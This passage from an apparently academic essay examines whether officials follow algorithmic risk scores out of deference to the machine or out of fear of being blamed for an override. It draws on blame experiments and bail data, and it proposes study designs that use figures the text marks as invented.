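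The Netherlands scores 38 on Hofstede's power distance index, about the same as the United States, so none of this shows how officials behave in a more hierarchical country. Researchers can reach such officials in large numbers. *Digital Technology, Meritocracy and Rent-seeking, Experiment in China (2025)* registers a randomised experiment with more than 2,000 Chinese civil servants. The experiment is about why local officials pursue digital projects, but a sample of that size could also support a proper test of whether they override algorithmic advice.

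### Fear of being blamed for an override

An official may know that the machine is wrong, feel no respect for it, and follow it anyway because a manager would punish an override. The official is at most deferring to the organisation, and perhaps only being prudent. As with an AI that speaks for an institution, the machine's influence comes from the organisation that backs it.

*The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, 2024) quotes the legal scholar Harry Surden's description of a judge's incentive to follow a risk score. If a judge releases a defendant despite a high score and the defendant commits a crime, the record contains a precise-looking warning that the judge ignored. A judge who follows the score can point to it if anything goes wrong.

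A little algebra shows how strong this incentive can be. Let $q$ be the official's own estimate of the probability that the recommendation is wrong. Let $B_f$ be the blame for following a wrong recommendation and $B_o$ the blame for overriding a right one. An official who cares only about avoiding blame will override when

$$qB_f > (1-q)B_o, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad q > \frac{B_o}{B_o + B_f}$$

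If wrongly overriding the machine and wrongly following it bring equal blame, the official overrides whenever the machine is more likely wrong than right. If wrongly overriding it brings four times as much blame, the official overrides only when the machine is more than 80 per cent likely to be wrong. An official who is 75 per cent sure that the machine is wrong will then follow it, and an observer could easily mistake this for deference.

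Evidence from real decisions fits this account but does not prove it. Ozer and colleagues cite research by Albright on bail in Kentucky, where a lenient recommendation made a lenient decision about 50 per cent more likely in marginal cases. Albright attributes this to judges expecting less blame for a mistake if they followed the recommendation. Ozer and colleagues also cite a school therapist who said he would be unlikely to go against an AI system that had flagged a student as potentially suicidal, because he might be liable.

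The public may not actually blame an official more for an override. Ozer and colleagues told Americans about a judge who gave a repeat drunk driver probation instead of prison. The driver then killed a pedestrian. Depending on the version, the judge had decided alone or had followed or rejected advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both. The first experiment pooled two samples, of 923 and 1,842 people.

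| What the judge did | Change in blame, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|
| Followed an algorithm that recommended probation | +9% |
| Overrode an algorithm that recommended prison | +6% |

Both figures are relative to a judge who decided alone. Following the algorithm did not protect the judge from blame, and overriding it brought no more blame than following it. The effects were small and did not reappear in a second experiment with a new sample. In the formula, $B_o$ and $B_f$ were about equal, so fear of public blame would give a judge little reason to follow advice he thought was probably wrong.

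However, officials may not know this and may act on a mistaken fear. They may also care more about what a manager thinks than about what the public thinks. A manager can count overrides, demand a written justification for each one and refuse a promotion. This study did not examine any of these pressures.

In the second experiment, people who trusted experts more also blamed a judge more for overriding the algorithm. If the same pattern holds across countries, officials will risk more blame for overriding an approved system where the public trusts experts more, and they will do it less often even if they don't think highly of the system themselves.

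The pilot survey offers a little evidence that company pressure doesn't explain everything. Sherman et al. found that agreement varied about four times as much between nations as between airlines within one nation. If the average range between nations was 53 points, the range between airlines was about 13. Pressure from individual managers should have produced larger differences between airlines, unless airlines in the same country had similar policies or their regulator had imposed the same ones.

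### Telling the two apart

The most direct test would vary whether anyone can find out about an override. Caseworkers would review recommendations, some with an error they could catch from the file, and mark anything that looked wrong before deciding, which would show who had noticed the error. A manager would see every override by half of the caseworkers, while nobody could trace the other half's decisions to the person who made them. The figures below are invented and show the share of caseworkers who follow a recommendation after marking it as wrong.

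| Explanation | Manager sees overrides | Nobody can trace them |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of sanction | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Deference to the machine | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Some of each | 0.50 | 0.30 |

The first column is the same in every row, so observing people at work under ordinary supervision can't distinguish between the rows. The 0.10 in the second column represents the share of people who follow a bad recommendation because changing it takes effort. Researchers could estimate that share by presenting the same errors as default entries on a form, without naming a system as their source.

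People who still comply when they are anonymous could be doing so out of loyalty to the employer who chose the system. To test this, another group could read a message from the manager saying that staff should use their own judgment when they disagree with the system. People who follow it out of respect for the manager should then override it more, while those who defer to the system itself should change little.

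Existing court records might also help distinguish deference from fear of blame. A released defendant who commits a crime makes the news, but nobody can tell whether a jailed defendant would have stayed out of trouble. A judge who fears blame should therefore override lenient recommendations more readily than harsh ones, while a judge who defers to the algorithm should seldom override either. Judges who simply prefer to be strict would also override lenient recommendations more often, so the comparison would have to include how each judge decided similar cases before the algorithm arrived.

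Power distance could affect deference to the machine or to the manager. If people who accept hierarchy follow wrong recommendations more than others only when the manager is watching, they are deferring to the manager. The difference would support the hypothesis that they defer to the machine only if it remained when nobody was watching.
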